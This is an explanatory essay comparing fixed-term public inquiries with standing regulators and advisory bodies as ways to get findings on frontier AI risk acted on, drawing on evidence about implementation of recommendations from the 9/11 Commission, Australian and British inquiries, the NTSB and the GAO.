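# Fixed-term inquiries and standing regulators: which is more likely to get findings on frontier AI risk acted on

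## What a fixed-term inquiry is and how it differs from a regulator

A fixed-term inquiry is a body that a government appoints to examine a question, report by a set date and then disband. Ministers have appointed them after fires, transport accidents, outbreaks of disease and decisions to go to war. The usual alternative is a permanent public body, which keeps working after each report and may have the power to give orders. A government that wants someone independent to examine the risks of frontier AI can use either or both.

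Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry, unlike a system built only to read X-rays. A model at the frontier when an inquiry opens may look ordinary by the time the inquiry reports. Governments want these models examined now because the models' abilities are growing faster than the rules around them, and because skills that help a programmer or a chemist can also help someone attack a network or make a weapon. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, spoke of a "material risk" to work and to the way society operates when he announced a royal commission into AI, according to Xinhua's *South Australia announces major inquiry into AI* (2026).

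### The main forms of inquiry

| Form | Who appoints the members | Who sets the terms of reference | Can it compel evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal commission (Australia, federal) | The Governor-General, on the government's advice | The Governor-General, on the government's advice | Yes |
| Inquiry under the UK Inquiries Act 2005 | A minister | The minister, after consulting the chair | Yes |
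| UK non-statutory review | Usually a minister | Usually a minister | No |
| US commission created by Congress | Members of Congress, sometimes with the president | Congress, by statute | Only if the statute allows it |

An inquiry's terms of reference state what it must examine, what it must leave out and when it must report. For an Australian royal commission, they are in the letters patent, the document by which the Governor-General appoints the commissioners. The *Royal Commissions Act 1902* allows a commission on almost anything connected with the "peace, order, and good government" of the country or with a public purpose, so a federal government could appoint one on a technology that has not yet hurt anyone. The states appoint their own commissions under separate laws.

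A federal commissioner can summon witnesses, demand documents and require a written statement, and a person who refuses without a reasonable excuse risks two years in prison. If the letters patent allow it, the commission can also ask a judge for a search warrant when it has reason to think someone might hide or destroy the material.

Royal commissions have gone out of fashion in the United Kingdom, where most public inquiries now run under the *Inquiries Act 2005*. The Act sets a narrower threshold. A minister may set up an inquiry where "particular events" have caused or could cause public concern, or where there is public concern that such events may have happened. This suits an inquiry into a specific AI failure better than a general look at what future models might do. The legal scholar Emma Ireton, in *Written evidence from Dr Emma Ireton (IBI0008)*, separates forensic inquiries, which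 reconstruct events in detail, from policy inquiries, which examine failures of systems and regulation to shape future policy. She adds a rarer third type, to acknowledge past harm. A review of frontier AI risk would be mostly a policy inquiry, and a minister might well find it easier to hold one outside the Act.

The minister would give up the power to compel evidence. The chair of an inquiry under the Act can by notice require people to testify, hand over documents, and produce "any other thing" for inspection, examination or testing. Read literally, that phrase could cover an AI model, though Parliament did not have AI models in mind in 2005. Ignoring the notice without a reasonable excuse is an offence, and the High Court can enforce it. In practice these powers work only where the courts can enforce them, which matters because most frontier developers have their headquarters in the United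 States or China.

The minister can change a statutory inquiry's terms of reference while it is running, restrict the publication of evidence on grounds such as national security or commercial sensitivity, and close the inquiry early. The Institute for Government's explainer *Public inquiries* notes that no minister has ever removed a chair or shut an inquiry down. A House of Lords committee proposed that ministers should need the chair's consent to change the terms of a running inquiry, but the UK Government rejected the proposal in its *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025).

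A non-statutory review cannot compel witnesses or take evidence under oath, but it has more freedom over its own procedure and tends to be quicker. According to the Institute for Government, statutory inquiries have taken twice as long on average. If witnesses refuse to cooperate, a minister can convert the review into a statutory inquiry, as happened with the inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon accounting software. A bill known as the Hillsborough Law would require public bodies and officials to assist non-statutory inquiries set up by a minister. MPs backed it in July 2026 and sent it to the House of Lords, as Civil Service World reported in *Duty of candour* (2026). The duty would not extend to private organisations, so an AI company could still decline to answer.

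In the United States, Congress creates commissions by passing a law. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) counts more than 170 since 1989, including bodies set up to organise anniversaries. Members of Congress choose some or all of the commissioners. Each law sets its commission's mandate, powers and termination date, so commissions can differ a good deal in what they are able to do.

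"Fixed-term" describes US commissions better than UK inquiries. The statute that creates a US commission normally sets its deadline. UK law sets no time frame for inquiries, and the government has agreed only that an indicative deadline may suit some of them. A UK inquiry therefore has a real reporting date only if the minister writes one into the terms of reference and holds the chair to it.

### One inquiry from start to finish

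The 9/11 Commission (formally the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States) shows the sequence clearly because Congress wrote most of it down in advance. President George W. Bush signed the founding law, *Public Law 107-306*, on 27 November 2002. It served as both the announcement and the terms of reference. The commission was to establish the facts and causes of the attacks of 11 September 2001, build on an earlier congressional inquiry without repeating it, and recommend corrective measures. Congress allowed $3 million for the work.

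The president chose the chairman, and party leaders in Congress chose the other nine members. No more than five of the ten could belong to one party, and none could be a government employee. The law allowed 18 days for the appointments, whereas 60 days is more typical, judging by the example in the Congressional Research Service's *Designing Congressional Commissions* (2018). According to a timeline on the local news site KQ2, Bush's first choice for chairman, former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, resigned on 13 December over possible conflicts of interest with his consulting clients, and the first choice for vice chairman had left two days earlier. Bush named Thomas Kean to replace Kissinger on 16 December, a day after the deadline. An AI inquiry could easily run into similar conflicts of interest, since many of the people who understand frontier models work for or advise the companies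 that build them.

The commission could issue subpoenas only if the chairman and vice chairman agreed or six members voted in favour, so the five members from one party could not issue one alone. If a witness disobeyed, a federal court could order compliance. The commission opened the first of its 12 public hearings on 31 March 2003 and issued two interim reports, in July and September.

The final report was due in late May 2004, 18 months after the law took effect. Congress later extended the deadline to 20 months and, in the same amendment, cut the commission's winding-up period from 60 days to 30. The commission published its report on 22 July 2004 and then had 30 days to brief Congress and circulate its findings before it closed.

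The main legislative response was a set of measures titled the "9/11 Commission Implementation Act of 2004", which Congress included in a larger law that the legal database Justia dates to 17 December 2004. By then the commission had been closed for almost four months. It had no staff or powers, so it could not have objected if Congress had passed something weaker or nothing at all.

### What an inquiry cannot do

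An inquiry can only make recommendations. According to the official notes to the *Inquiries Act 2005*, inquiries are not courts, and their findings "cannot and do not have legal effect". US congressional commissions that deal with policy also lack the power to carry out their proposals. Ireton points out that British ministers have no statutory duty to reply to an inquiry's recommendations or to give reasons for rejecting them. By convention they publish a response within about six months, but she describes the quality and timing of these responses as inconsistent.

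The other limit is that the inquiry ends. The House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee, in *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes* (2024), complained that inquiries cannot pursue the government "because the moment they report, they cease to exist". In fact, a UK statutory inquiry ends when the chair, having delivered the report, tells the minister that the work is complete, and the 9/11 Commission had 30 days after its report before it closed. The practical effect is much the same. Responsibility passes to the commissioning government, which appointed the inquiry and receives its report, and which may be the body the report criticises.

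A standing regulator is a permanent public body that can make or enforce binding requirements. When the US Federal Aviation Administration finds a dangerous fault in a type of aircraft, it can issue a directive that airlines must obey, without first persuading a minister. But a regulator can act on its own findings only within the powers the legislature has already given it. If a finding calls for a new power, the regulator has to ask for one, much as an inquiry would. This is a serious limit for frontier AI, because a regulator whose founding law predates the technology may find that the requirements it most wants to impose are outside its remit.

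Some permanent public bodies test, investigate or recommend but cannot give orders. These are standing advisory bodies. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates air crashes, determines their probable causes and recommends changes, but it cannot compel an airline or the Federal Aviation Administration to adopt them. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is another such body. Because a standing advisory body outlasts a fixed-term inquiry, it can repeat a recommendation the next year, check what happened to the last one and bring new evidence when the technology changes.

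### Two things that look like fixed-term inquiries

A sunset clause makes a law or an agency lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The 1994 US federal ban on many semi-automatic weapons had a ten-year sunset clause and lapsed in September 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Texas applies sunset clauses to many of its state agencies. An inquiry closes because it has finished its task, and its closure leaves every existing rule in place, whereas a sunset clause ends rules that people had to obey. A government could attach a sunset clause to a new AI regulator, which would make the regulator temporary without turning it into an inquiry.

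Parliamentary committees also hold inquiries, sometimes to a deadline. The House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee, which complained about vanishing inquiries, itself ceased to exist when it published its report on 16 September 2024. The government had two months to respond, according to UK Parliament's summary of the report (2024), but took nearly five. These inquiries are only a partial comparison because politicians run them. Committee members have party loyalties that an independent chair should not have. They also keep their seats after the committee closes, so they can continue to ask questions and vote on the subject, which former commissioners cannot do.

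### What counts as acting on a finding

Almost any fixed-term inquiry will look useful compared with no examination at all. A harder test is whether the same findings about the same models would have led to more action if they had come from a standing regulator or advisory body. Such closely matched cases are rare, so most of the evidence has to come from other subjects and from bodies that did somewhat different jobs.

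Several bodies have to act before an inquiry's finding changes anything. The commissioning government decides whether to accept a recommendation, which means stating that it agrees with it in full, in part or in principle. Departments and agencies then implement the recommendation, along with the legislature if the change needs a new law. AI companies then have to comply. An implemented recommendation is durable if it is still in force after the commissioning government has left office.

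A regulator using its existing powers doesn't need anyone else to accept its findings before it acts. An inquiry's acceptance rate therefore has no equivalent for a regulator, and a high rate is little evidence of which body works better. Implementation and durability can be compared, but with some care, because a regulator tends to pursue problems it already has the power to fix, while an inquiry can recommend things that no existing body could do.

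## How often governments act on inquiry reports

There is no reliable overall figure for how often governments act on inquiry reports. Published counts of how many recommendations were implemented range from about a fifth to nearly four fifths, and much of that gap comes from counting different things. A fair count would track whether each recommendation arrived in time for someone to use it, and whether the government accepted it, implemented it and kept it in place.

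### Multiplying the four steps

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 90% of recommendations arrive in time, that governments accept 70% of those and implement 60% of what they accept, and that 70% of the implemented changes survive a change of government. Out of 100 recommendations, governments would accept 63 and implement about 38, and about 26 would still be in force under the next government. A minister could truthfully say that the government had accepted 70% of the recommendations that reached it in time, even though only about a quarter of all the recommendations would last.

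Because the shares are multiplied together, raising the lowest one can increase the result the most. If every inquiry reported in time, the result would rise only from 0.26 to 0.29. Raising the implementation rate from 60% to 90% would increase it to about 0.40.

Each share covers only the recommendations that got through the step before, so it would be a mistake to multiply one country's acceptance rate by another's implementation rate. The steps also affect each other. A government that accepts everything on publication day will probably implement a smaller share of what it accepted than one that rejects what it doesn't intend to do. Most of a single inquiry's recommendations arrive together in its final report, so they usually all arrive in time or all arrive late. If a parliament passes its main law on frontier AI a month before the report comes out, every recommendation about the contents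 of that law is late.

### Why counts of implementation mislead

Governments often accept a recommendation "in principle", which commits them to the aim but leaves the method, the money and the date open. Ireton (2025), in *Framing, Implementing, and Monitoring Public Inquiry Recommendations*, writes that implementation is quite often partial, diluted or late, and that governments sometimes forget the recommendation altogether. Some of these failures begin on publication day, when ministers may face heavy pressure to promise everything at once, according to barristers in 5 Essex Chambers' *Public Inquiries and their Recommendations*. They give Boris Johnson's response, as prime minister, to the first report on the Grenfell Tower fire as a possible example. Counting acceptance in principle as full acceptance therefore produces a high acceptance rate that is a rather weak predictor of implementation.

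Implementation figures usually come from the departments responsible for the work. Those departments have an interest in calling it finished, and may sincerely believe that a new policy document has finished it. Ireton warns that official tracking can hide failures when the reports behind it are overstated or incomplete. Self-reporting remains normal in the UK. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations*, the UK Government and the devolved administrations will publish their own progress updates every May and November, starting in November 2026.

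A simple count also gives a trivial recommendation the same weight as a major one. Researchers writing in The Political Quarterly sorted the recommendations of three hospital inquiries by the kind of policy tool they called for. They label one kind "sermons", meaning attempts to change behaviour through information or moral argument, often with no incentive or sanction behind them. Sermons made up 89% of the recommendations from the Ely Hospital inquiry, 66% from the Bristol Royal Infirmary inquiry and 63% from the Mid Staffordshire NHS trust inquiry. One of the Bristol sermons was that training for every health profession should be "imbued" with the principle that staff and patients are partners. It is hard to say what would count as implementing that, and an official could mark it as done after adding a slide to a training course.

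Inquiries also differ in how many recommendations they make. The Mid Staffordshire inquiry made 290, the Bichard Inquiry into the murders of two schoolgirls in Soham made 31, and the Independent Jersey Care Inquiry made 8. Pooling the recommendations gives Mid Staffordshire about 36 times as much weight as Jersey, regardless of how important the two subjects are.

The hardest problem with counting adopted recommendations is that some reforms would have happened anyway. Congress created the post of director of national intelligence in 2004, after the 9/11 Commission recommended it. But the idea goes back at least to a 1971 report, and Lee Hamilton, the commission's vice chairman, had endorsed it publicly before the commission started work (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012, *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*). The commission may still have made the difference, since the idea had not been adopted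 in three decades. Recording the recommendation as adopted doesn't show whether the commission caused the reform. To judge that, researchers need to find out what officials were planning before the report arrived, and very few researchers who count adopted recommendations do this.

### The dispute over Aboriginal deaths in custody

Australia's Royal Commission into Aboriginal Deaths in Custody ran from 1987 to 1991 and made 339 recommendations to federal, state and territory governments. In 2017 the federal minister for Indigenous affairs commissioned the consultancy Deloitte Access Economics to find out how many the governments had implemented. For its *Review of the implementation of the recommendations of the Royal Commission* (2018, hosted by the National Indigenous Australians Agency), Deloitte searched existing documents for government actions on each recommendation, then asked federal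 agencies and the state and territory governments what it had missed. It graded implementation on a four-point scale.

| Rating | What Deloitte meant by it | Share of recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Nothing further to do | 64% |
| Mostly complete | Significant progress, but not in full | 14% |
| Partially complete | Some elements in place | 16% |
| Not implemented | No directly related progress | 6% |

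The top two rows add up to 78%, the figure the Australian Government later reported to the United Nations. But in mid-2020, during protests over deaths in custody, Ken Wyatt, then minister for Indigenous Australians, tweeted that the federal government had fully or mostly implemented 91% of the recommendations for which it was responsible. An assistant minister repeated that figure in the Senate in March 2021. By Deloitte's division of responsibility, the 91% applies to at most 223 of the 339 recommendations. The other 116 are the responsibility of the states and territories alone, and 81 of those concern coronial matters, alternatives to custody or prison safety.

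Deloitte's percentages also depend on choices that are not apparent from the headline. Deloitte gave every jurisdiction equal weight, so Tasmania counted as much as New South Wales. It counted whole recommendations, although NIAA's *Review of the implementation of the Royal Commission into Aboriginal Deaths*, the agency's web page on the exercise, gives the number of subparts as 547. It assessed what governments had done, which it called outputs, but not whether those actions had worked.

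Within weeks, a group of academics called Deloitte's report "misleadingly positive" (recounted in Godwin, 2021, *The dangers of misinformation surrounding Aboriginal deaths in custody*). They set out a longer case three years later in *30 years on* (Anthony, Jordan and colleagues, 2021), objecting that Deloitte relied on what agencies told it and apparently did little to check whether an action was relevant to the recommendation or whether the agency's account was true. They add that some of the actions Deloitte listed came from old progress reports, and that governments had since reversed them.

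Their best example is Recommendation 188, which asked governments to negotiate guidelines with Aboriginal organisations for applying the principle of self-determination to any policy particularly affecting Aboriginal people. Deloitte rated it fully implemented in every jurisdiction, which is hard to reconcile with the federal government's record. The government abolished the national Indigenous representative body in 2004–05, and in 2007 it imposed emergency legislation on Aboriginal communities in the Northern Territory with minimal input from residents.

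The academics' criticism of outcomes is important, but it doesn't show whether governments acted on the royal commission's report. In 1991, 1,232 of every 100,000 First Nations Australians were in prison. By December 2020 the number was 2,333, and the First Nations share of all prisoners had risen from 14% to nearly 30%. Deaths in custody averaged 16 a year after the royal commission, compared with 10 a year in the period it investigated. Deloitte's consultants also reported that the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander share of the prison population had doubled, but they found that the death rate among Aboriginal people in custody had halved. Deaths can rise while the death rate falls if many more people are in custody.

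None of this shows by itself that governments failed to implement the recommendations, because a government can carry out a recommendation faithfully and find that it doesn't work. But Deloitte's results suggest that the explanation lies in which recommendations were left incomplete. The themes with the lowest shares of completed recommendations were self-determination, alternatives to custody and breaking the cycle of offending. Two of those three directly affect how many people are imprisoned, which the commission had identified as the central problem. A government could therefore complete most of the list and leave the main problem largely untouched. The same could easily happen with an AI inquiry if a government set up every proposed working group but dropped the proposal to test models before release.

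Anthony and colleagues also overstate their case in places. They say their earlier research suggested that governments had implemented "very few" of the recommendations, which is hard to reconcile with the new coroners' laws that Deloitte lists for several states. They also point out that offensive language is still an offence everywhere in Australia, but the recommendation asked only that police should not normally arrest or charge people for swearing in encounters the police had started, and that police services should monitor such charges. How police use the offence is better evidence. In Queensland, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people receive about a third of all charges for offensive language against police officers.

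Between 2022 and 2024, New South Wales audited the 109 royal commission recommendations that concern its prison service and prison health service. The NSW Government's *Aboriginal Deaths in Custody Thematic Review* calls it a "common misnomer" that the recommendations have not been fully implemented. It also acknowledges that governments had done limited work to document what had been implemented and make it public. Officials and outside experts ran the audit, but some of the experts came from the two agencies under review, so it was only partly independent. More than thirty years after the royal commission reported, people who have studied the recommendations closely still disagree about whether governments carried out most of them or hardly any.

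### The British record

The most quoted British figure comes from the Institute for Government, which found in 2017 that parliamentary select committees had given dedicated oversight to only 6 of the 68 public inquiries held since 1990. Those inquiries had produced more than 2,600 recommendations and cost at least £639 million. The institute's Marcus Shepheard uses the oversight figure in *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change* to argue that MPs should do much more.

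The 6 in 68 figure measures whether a committee of MPs followed up, not whether the government acted. A government can implement a report that no committee examines, or neglect one that MPs watch closely. Shepheard singles out Mid Staffordshire as the best case of follow-up. The Health Committee held a dedicated investigation, and the Department of Health published an interim plan within a month and a detailed two-volume one nine months later. In 2024 an expert panel working for MPs reviewed the recommendations from Mid Staffordshire and from a later inquiry into maternity care at Morecambe Bay. The Independent reported that the panel still rated progress as requiring improvement, nine or more years after the government of the day had accepted the recommendations.

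Some inquiries led to change. After the inquiry into the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, regulators, government and industry changed how they ran offshore operations, and Shepheard notes that no accident like it has happened since. Parliament passed strict gun controls after the Dunblane inquiry. But investigators of the 2005 London bombings noted that nobody had acted on a call from the 1988 inquiry into the King's Cross fire for better emergency radio communication. The Mid Staffordshire inquiry had to repeat a recommendation on certifying deaths that the inquiry into the murders by the doctor Harold Shipman had made.

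These failures came to light only because another disaster led to another investigation. A neglected recommendation probably goes unnoticed if it never contributes to a second disaster, and an implemented one that prevents a disaster attracts no attention either. Famous cases therefore can't show how often governments act on recommendations, and Shepheard writes that for most recommendations there is no good account of what happened. The totals are also uncertain. The Solicitors Journal quotes a later Institute for Government figure of 3,175 recommendations from 54 inquiries between 1990 and 2024. That count covers a longer period but fewer inquiries, so the institute presumably used a different rule for which ones to include.

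#### The Thirlwall table

The closest thing to a large British count of how many inquiry recommendations are implemented covers only health care. Lawyers for the Thirlwall Inquiry, which the government set up to examine events surrounding the deaths of babies at the Countess of Chester Hospital, compiled a table showing what had become of recommendations from three decades of inquiries and reviews. The Institute for Government summarised the table in December 2025, reporting that "just 302" of more than 1,400 recommendations from 29 inquiries had been adopted, a little over a fifth.

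The institute's wording is stronger than the table can support. The Thirlwall Inquiry's (2024) lawyers coloured an entry green where they had found public evidence of implementation. They left it blank if the government had rejected the recommendation or had started work but not finished, or if the evidence was insufficient. A blank can therefore mean that a hospital changed its practice but nobody published anything about it, so the 302 are best read as a minimum.

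How far above is disputed. Some of the main participants in the inquiry argued that implementation was considerably better than the table suggested, according to the Solicitors Journal. The Department of Health and Social Care had already commented on a draft, and in February 2026 the Thirlwall Inquiry (2026) published an updated version with notes on implementation from the department and NHS England. Those notes fill some gaps, but they rely on the bodies that were responsible for implementation.

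A low share is also not always a bad sign, because the blanks include recommendations that ministers considered and rejected, sometimes for good reasons such as cost. The table therefore combines failures at two of the four steps, acceptance and implementation. Someone designing an AI inquiry would want to know which was more common, because the remedies differ. The inquiry should test its proposals with ministers and officials before publishing if it expects rejection, and arrange for someone to check on progress if it expects neglect.

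#### Costs and results

In the same December 2025 analysis, the Institute for Government found that the average cost of a UK inquiry rose from £8.2 million in 2005–2014 to £69.4 million in the following ten years, and counted a record 27 inquiries under way. It concluded that inquiries too often fail to deliver change, but it based this mainly on the Thirlwall table and examples of repeated disasters, so the conclusion has the same weaknesses as that evidence.

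The small Bichard Inquiry had no statutory powers, held 16 days of public hearings and took eight months. The institute ranks it among the most effective the UK has held and credits it with major changes, including criminal-record checks. The Grenfell inquiry, by contrast, lasted seven years, during which the UK had five prime ministers and seven secretaries of state in the responsible department. Comparing two inquiries proves little, and Bichard's subject was much narrower. Still, a long inquiry is likely to report to ministers who did not commission it and may not want it.

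In 2024, the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee called any failure to implement an inquiry's recommendations "inexcusable", particularly when the government had accepted them. Witnesses told it the patient deaths at Mid Staffordshire might have been less likely if the government had carried out the recommendations of the 2001 Bristol report. They also said the Grenfell fire might never have happened if the government had made the changes recommended after an earlier fire at Lakanal House.

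Both claims are plausible, but they depend on what would have happened otherwise, which the committee had no way of testing. The Lakanal House recommendations also came from an inquest, a coroner's investigation into a death. The committee's evidence shows that neglect happens and can have very serious consequences, but not how common it is, since witnesses naturally brought the worst cases.

Ireton reports much higher rates for some Australian inquiries, which reached 100% implementation of accepted recommendations after the government appointed an independent monitor to check on progress. This figure is not directly comparable with the British one in the Thirlwall table, because it leaves out recommendations the government rejected, while the British total includes them.

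### Why governments appoint inquiries, and what they learn

Many people suspect that ministers appoint inquiries to get scandals out of the news. In *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (2010), the political scientist Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan tested a version of this by comparing British crises that led to an inquiry with those that did not. He found that short-term blame avoidance, media attention and the government's popularity all strongly influenced the decision. This is about as good as the evidence on motives gets, because a study of completed inquiries alone could not have shown why ministers chose to hold them.

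His study covers only the decision to appoint an inquiry, so it can't show whether inquiries set up to avoid blame produce fewer results. A minister may appoint one cynically and then find the report impossible to ignore. An AI inquiry shouldn't be dismissed just because the government announced it while under political pressure.

Research on what happens after an inquiry reports relies more on case studies. In *Commissions of Inquiry and Policy Change* (2014), Gregory Inwood and Carolyn Johns collected case studies of Canadian commissions, whose reported effects varied widely. Such studies can trace how a proposal moved through government, who supported it and where it stalled. They can't show what share of Canadian commissions succeeded, because scholars tend to choose commissions that were already prominent.

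Alastair Stark is more optimistic than most. In *Public Inquiries, Policy Learning, and the Threat of Future Crises* (2018), he compares inquiries that followed disasters in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and concludes that governments learn more from them than critics allow. Part of the disagreement is about what to count. A tally of implemented recommendations leaves out changes in how officials think about a problem. In Britain, for example, Shepheard credits the Macpherson report on the police response to the murder of Stephen Lawrence with establishing the concept of "institutional racism" in public life.

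Learning of this kind is real but hard to verify, and counting it makes it too easy to call any inquiry a success. Stark's cases also all followed disasters, when governments have unusually strong reasons to learn, so they are a weaker guide to an inquiry that opens before anything has gone badly wrong. His later book with Sophie Yates, *Public Inquiries and Policy Design* (2024), is more practical. Ireton draws on it to advise that recommendations should form a coherent set and that a small number of bodies should be responsible for carrying them out. Ireton adds that a shorter list of focused recommendations is more likely to be accepted and acted on, though this comes from practitioners' experience and no one seems to have tested it on a large sample.

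### When American commissions lead to reform

The United States has the best statistical evidence, mostly because it appoints so many commissions. In the first systematic study, published in 1975, Thomas Wolanin traced the government's response to 99 of them. The president's administration or Congress acted on at least one important recommendation from roughly half. This measure is generous, since a commission that made seventy proposals counts as a success if the government acts on a single important one. Amy Zegart instead counted individual proposals for intelligence reform in the decade before the 9/11 attacks and found that the government had not implemented the vast majority.

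In *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), the political scientist Jordan Tama examined all 51 national security commissions that reported between the start of the Reagan administration in 1981 and the end of 2006, to try to explain why some commissions succeed and others don't. He divided them into crisis commissions, which the government creates after a disaster or scandal, and agenda commissions, which it creates to advance a policy when there has been no disaster or scandal.

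To measure the commissions' influence, he interviewed 209 commissioners, staff members and other officials, and based each commission's impact score on their ratings, from one (no impact) to five (very large impact). He also checked whether the government had adopted each commission's main proposals, at least in part, within two years. The median impact score was 2.95. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a commission on assigning women to roles in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33, according to Holsti and colleagues.

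Crisis commissions had much more influence than agenda commissions. Tama argues that a disaster makes the existing policy unpopular, but politicians often can't agree on a replacement. A unanimous report from respected members of both parties gives them a proposal to unite behind. In calmer times, agencies and interest groups that prefer the existing policy can usually block such a proposal. He concludes that, ironically, commissions appointed to deflect pressure tend to produce more reform than those appointed to influence policy.

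Governments make reforms after disasters whether or not they appoint a commission, so the disaster itself might cause the reforms that follow a commission's report. Tama's case studies address this problem more persuasively than his statistical tests, which control for several other factors but can't fully rule it out because his sample contains no disasters without commissions.

President George W. Bush created the Robb-Silberman Commission in 2004 after inspectors found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Critics said it was meant to shift blame from the White House to the intelligence agencies. It made 74 proposals, including a single national security service inside the FBI and a new national security division in the Justice Department. The FBI's director opposed the first, and Justice Department officials were split over the second. Bush ordered agency heads to explain how they would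 implement each proposal, and his homeland security adviser, Frances Townsend, met them frequently to press for action. Both reorganisations went ahead within about a year. Tama reports that the White House had not been considering changes on that scale before the commission reported, and a Justice Department official told him that "they wouldn't have happened but for the commission".

This is much stronger evidence than a list of recommendations marked as implemented, because it covers what officials were planning beforehand and who resisted. It also suggests that the commission needed a president willing to overrule his own agencies and an adviser with the time to follow up with them.

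Tama found two other patterns. Commissions with narrow mandates led to more reform than those with broad ones, because it is easier to agree on a smaller question and to campaign for the answer. Commissions created by the president or an agency did better than those created by Congress, which takes longer to pass a law and appoint members. The second finding may be less useful in countries such as Australia and the United Kingdom, where the executive appoints nearly all royal commissions and public inquiries. The 9/11 Commission had the highest score even though Congress created it and its mandate was broad, which suggests that both patterns are only tendencies.

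Agreement among the members seems to help. Tama (2011) found in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* that more than two thirds of the panels he studied issued unanimous reports. He contrasts them with President Barack Obama's commission on the national debt, whose plan stalled. Twelve of its 18 members were serving in Congress, and only 11 members backed the final proposals. There was also no sense of crisis, and the commission dealt with taxes and spending, which affect voters directly, so it's hard to say how much the split mattered.

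The research probably makes commissions look better than they are. Many of the interviewees had served on the commissions they were rating. The two-year test gives credit for partial adoption and doesn't check whether a reform worked or lasted. In their reviews of the book, Erik Dahl called this standard rather low, though reasonable because a commission can't control what happens after it closes, and Glenn Hastedt gave an example of a reform that meets it. Congress set up a board to protect privacy and civil liberties after the 9/11 Commission proposed one, but by 2012 Hastedt thought it had been virtually invisible under two presidents. Loch Johnson pointed out that Congress had also stripped the new director of national intelligence of meaningful power over budgets and staff. Among the four steps, Tama's adoption measure falls somewhere between acceptance and implementation.

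His results also come from one country and one field, national security. Reviewers noted his caution that commissions on domestic policy may find it harder to get their proposals onto the agenda. Frontier AI is partly a national security issue, but it also concerns jobs, consumer products and some very large companies.

Zegart's bleaker results may be compatible with Tama's. Most of the commissions she studied reported in the 1990s without a major crisis behind them, and he would expect such commissions to fail. An inquiry into frontier AI that begins before any serious disaster would fall into the same group. There are exceptions, including a commission on cybersecurity, a subject close to frontier AI. In January 2021 Congress overrode a presidential veto to pass a defence bill containing 25 of that commission's recommendations, as Tama describes in Good Authority's *Members of Congress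 want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion*. A large bill that Congress has to pass every year is a convenient place to put such proposals. We can't calculate the commission's success rate without knowing how many recommendations it made in total.

An agenda commission can also succeed late. In January 2001 a commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned that a direct attack on Americans at home was likely within 25 years. The press barely covered the warning, and the new Bush administration largely ignored it. After the September 11 attacks, Senator Joseph Lieberman called both men to testify and wrote a bill based on their main proposal. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, combining about 22 organisations and 180,000 employees. Someone counting which inquiries had been acted on in August 2001 would have recorded this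 one as a complete failure. The proposal was still usable after the attacks because the structure of the US government had hardly changed. Recommendations about particular AI models could be out of date well before a crisis leads a government to consider them.

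## How well standing regulators and advisory bodies do

Permanent bodies that can only make recommendations usually report that governments carry out most of them, often between two thirds and four fifths. That is much higher than the roughly one fifth in the Thirlwall table of British health inquiries, but these bodies mostly recommend smaller changes and can repeat their recommendations for years. Standing regulators can act on their findings themselves, and when they fail, it is often because they stopped looking for problems, or found one and didn't use their powers.

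### Bodies that can only recommend

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) keeps an unusually detailed public record of what happens to its recommendations. In 2019 it reported that recipients had acted favourably on more than 80% of the over 14,900 recommendations it had issued since 1967. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page shows that in 2025 the board issued 131 recommendations, closed 67 because the recipient had responded acceptably, and closed 9 because the recipient had not. The acceptable closures were 88% of those 76. The 131 issued that year are a poor base for a success rate, because the board often closes recommendations years after issuing them.

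The 88% also leaves out every recommendation that is still open, so a recipient that stalls for ten years doesn't lower the figure until the board gives up and closes the file. Recipients also differ widely. For *Up in the Air*, InvestigateTV journalists reviewed the board's aviation recommendations since 2000. The board had sent 1,396 of the 1,752 to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the board had closed nearly a quarter of those as unacceptable or replaced them with a new recommendation after another crash. The Federal Railroad Administration looks much worse. It had acted on 5 of 81 NTSB recommendations, according to a journalism centre's analysis that Trains.com covered in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026). How bad that is depends on how long the other 76 have been open.

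The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, uses a cleaner measure. It calculates what share of a given year's recommendations agencies have implemented after four years, though that is a long time in frontier AI. The share has been roughly 70% to 80% in recent years, according to its annual performance reports. The GAO makes well over a thousand recommendations a year, so a few unusual cases can't change the figure much.

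Governments have implemented, in whole or in part, about two thirds of the law reform reports that the Law Commission of England and Wales has produced since Parliament created it in 1965. The Commission counts reports rather than individual recommendations. It sets no time limit, so a report that Parliament enacted after fifteen years counts the same as one it enacted in the next session.

| Body | What it counts | Share implemented | Time allowed |
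|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | All recommendations since 1967, as of 2019 | More than 80% | No limit |
| NTSB | Recommendations it closed in 2025 as acceptable or unacceptable | 88% (67 of 76) | No limit |
| GAO | Recommendations it made four years earlier | Roughly 70–80% in recent years | Four years |
| Law Commission | Law reform reports since 1965 | About two thirds, in whole or in part | No limit |

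The gap between these figures and the inquiry figures does not show that permanent bodies are three or four times as effective, partly because some recommendations are easier to check than others. The NTSB's *Status Explanation* describes a typical recommendation as one that identifies a specific problem and specifies how to correct it. The NTSB's recommendations on the DHC-3, a small propeller aircraft, led to better inspection criteria and clearer assembly procedures in the maintenance guidance. Anyone with the manual can check those changes, but there is no comparable way to check whether training has been "imbued" with partnership, as the Bristol inquiry wanted.

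The NTSB also makes recommendations selectively. It adopted 1,436 investigative reports in 2025 and issued 131 recommendations, according to its *2025 Annual Report to Congress*, so the great majority of its reports can't have led to any. A fixed-term inquiry that made no recommendations would look like a waste of money, which probably pushes inquiries to recommend more than they need to. The NTSB and GAO also publish their implementation rates, which gives them some incentive to make recommendations they expect to be implemented.

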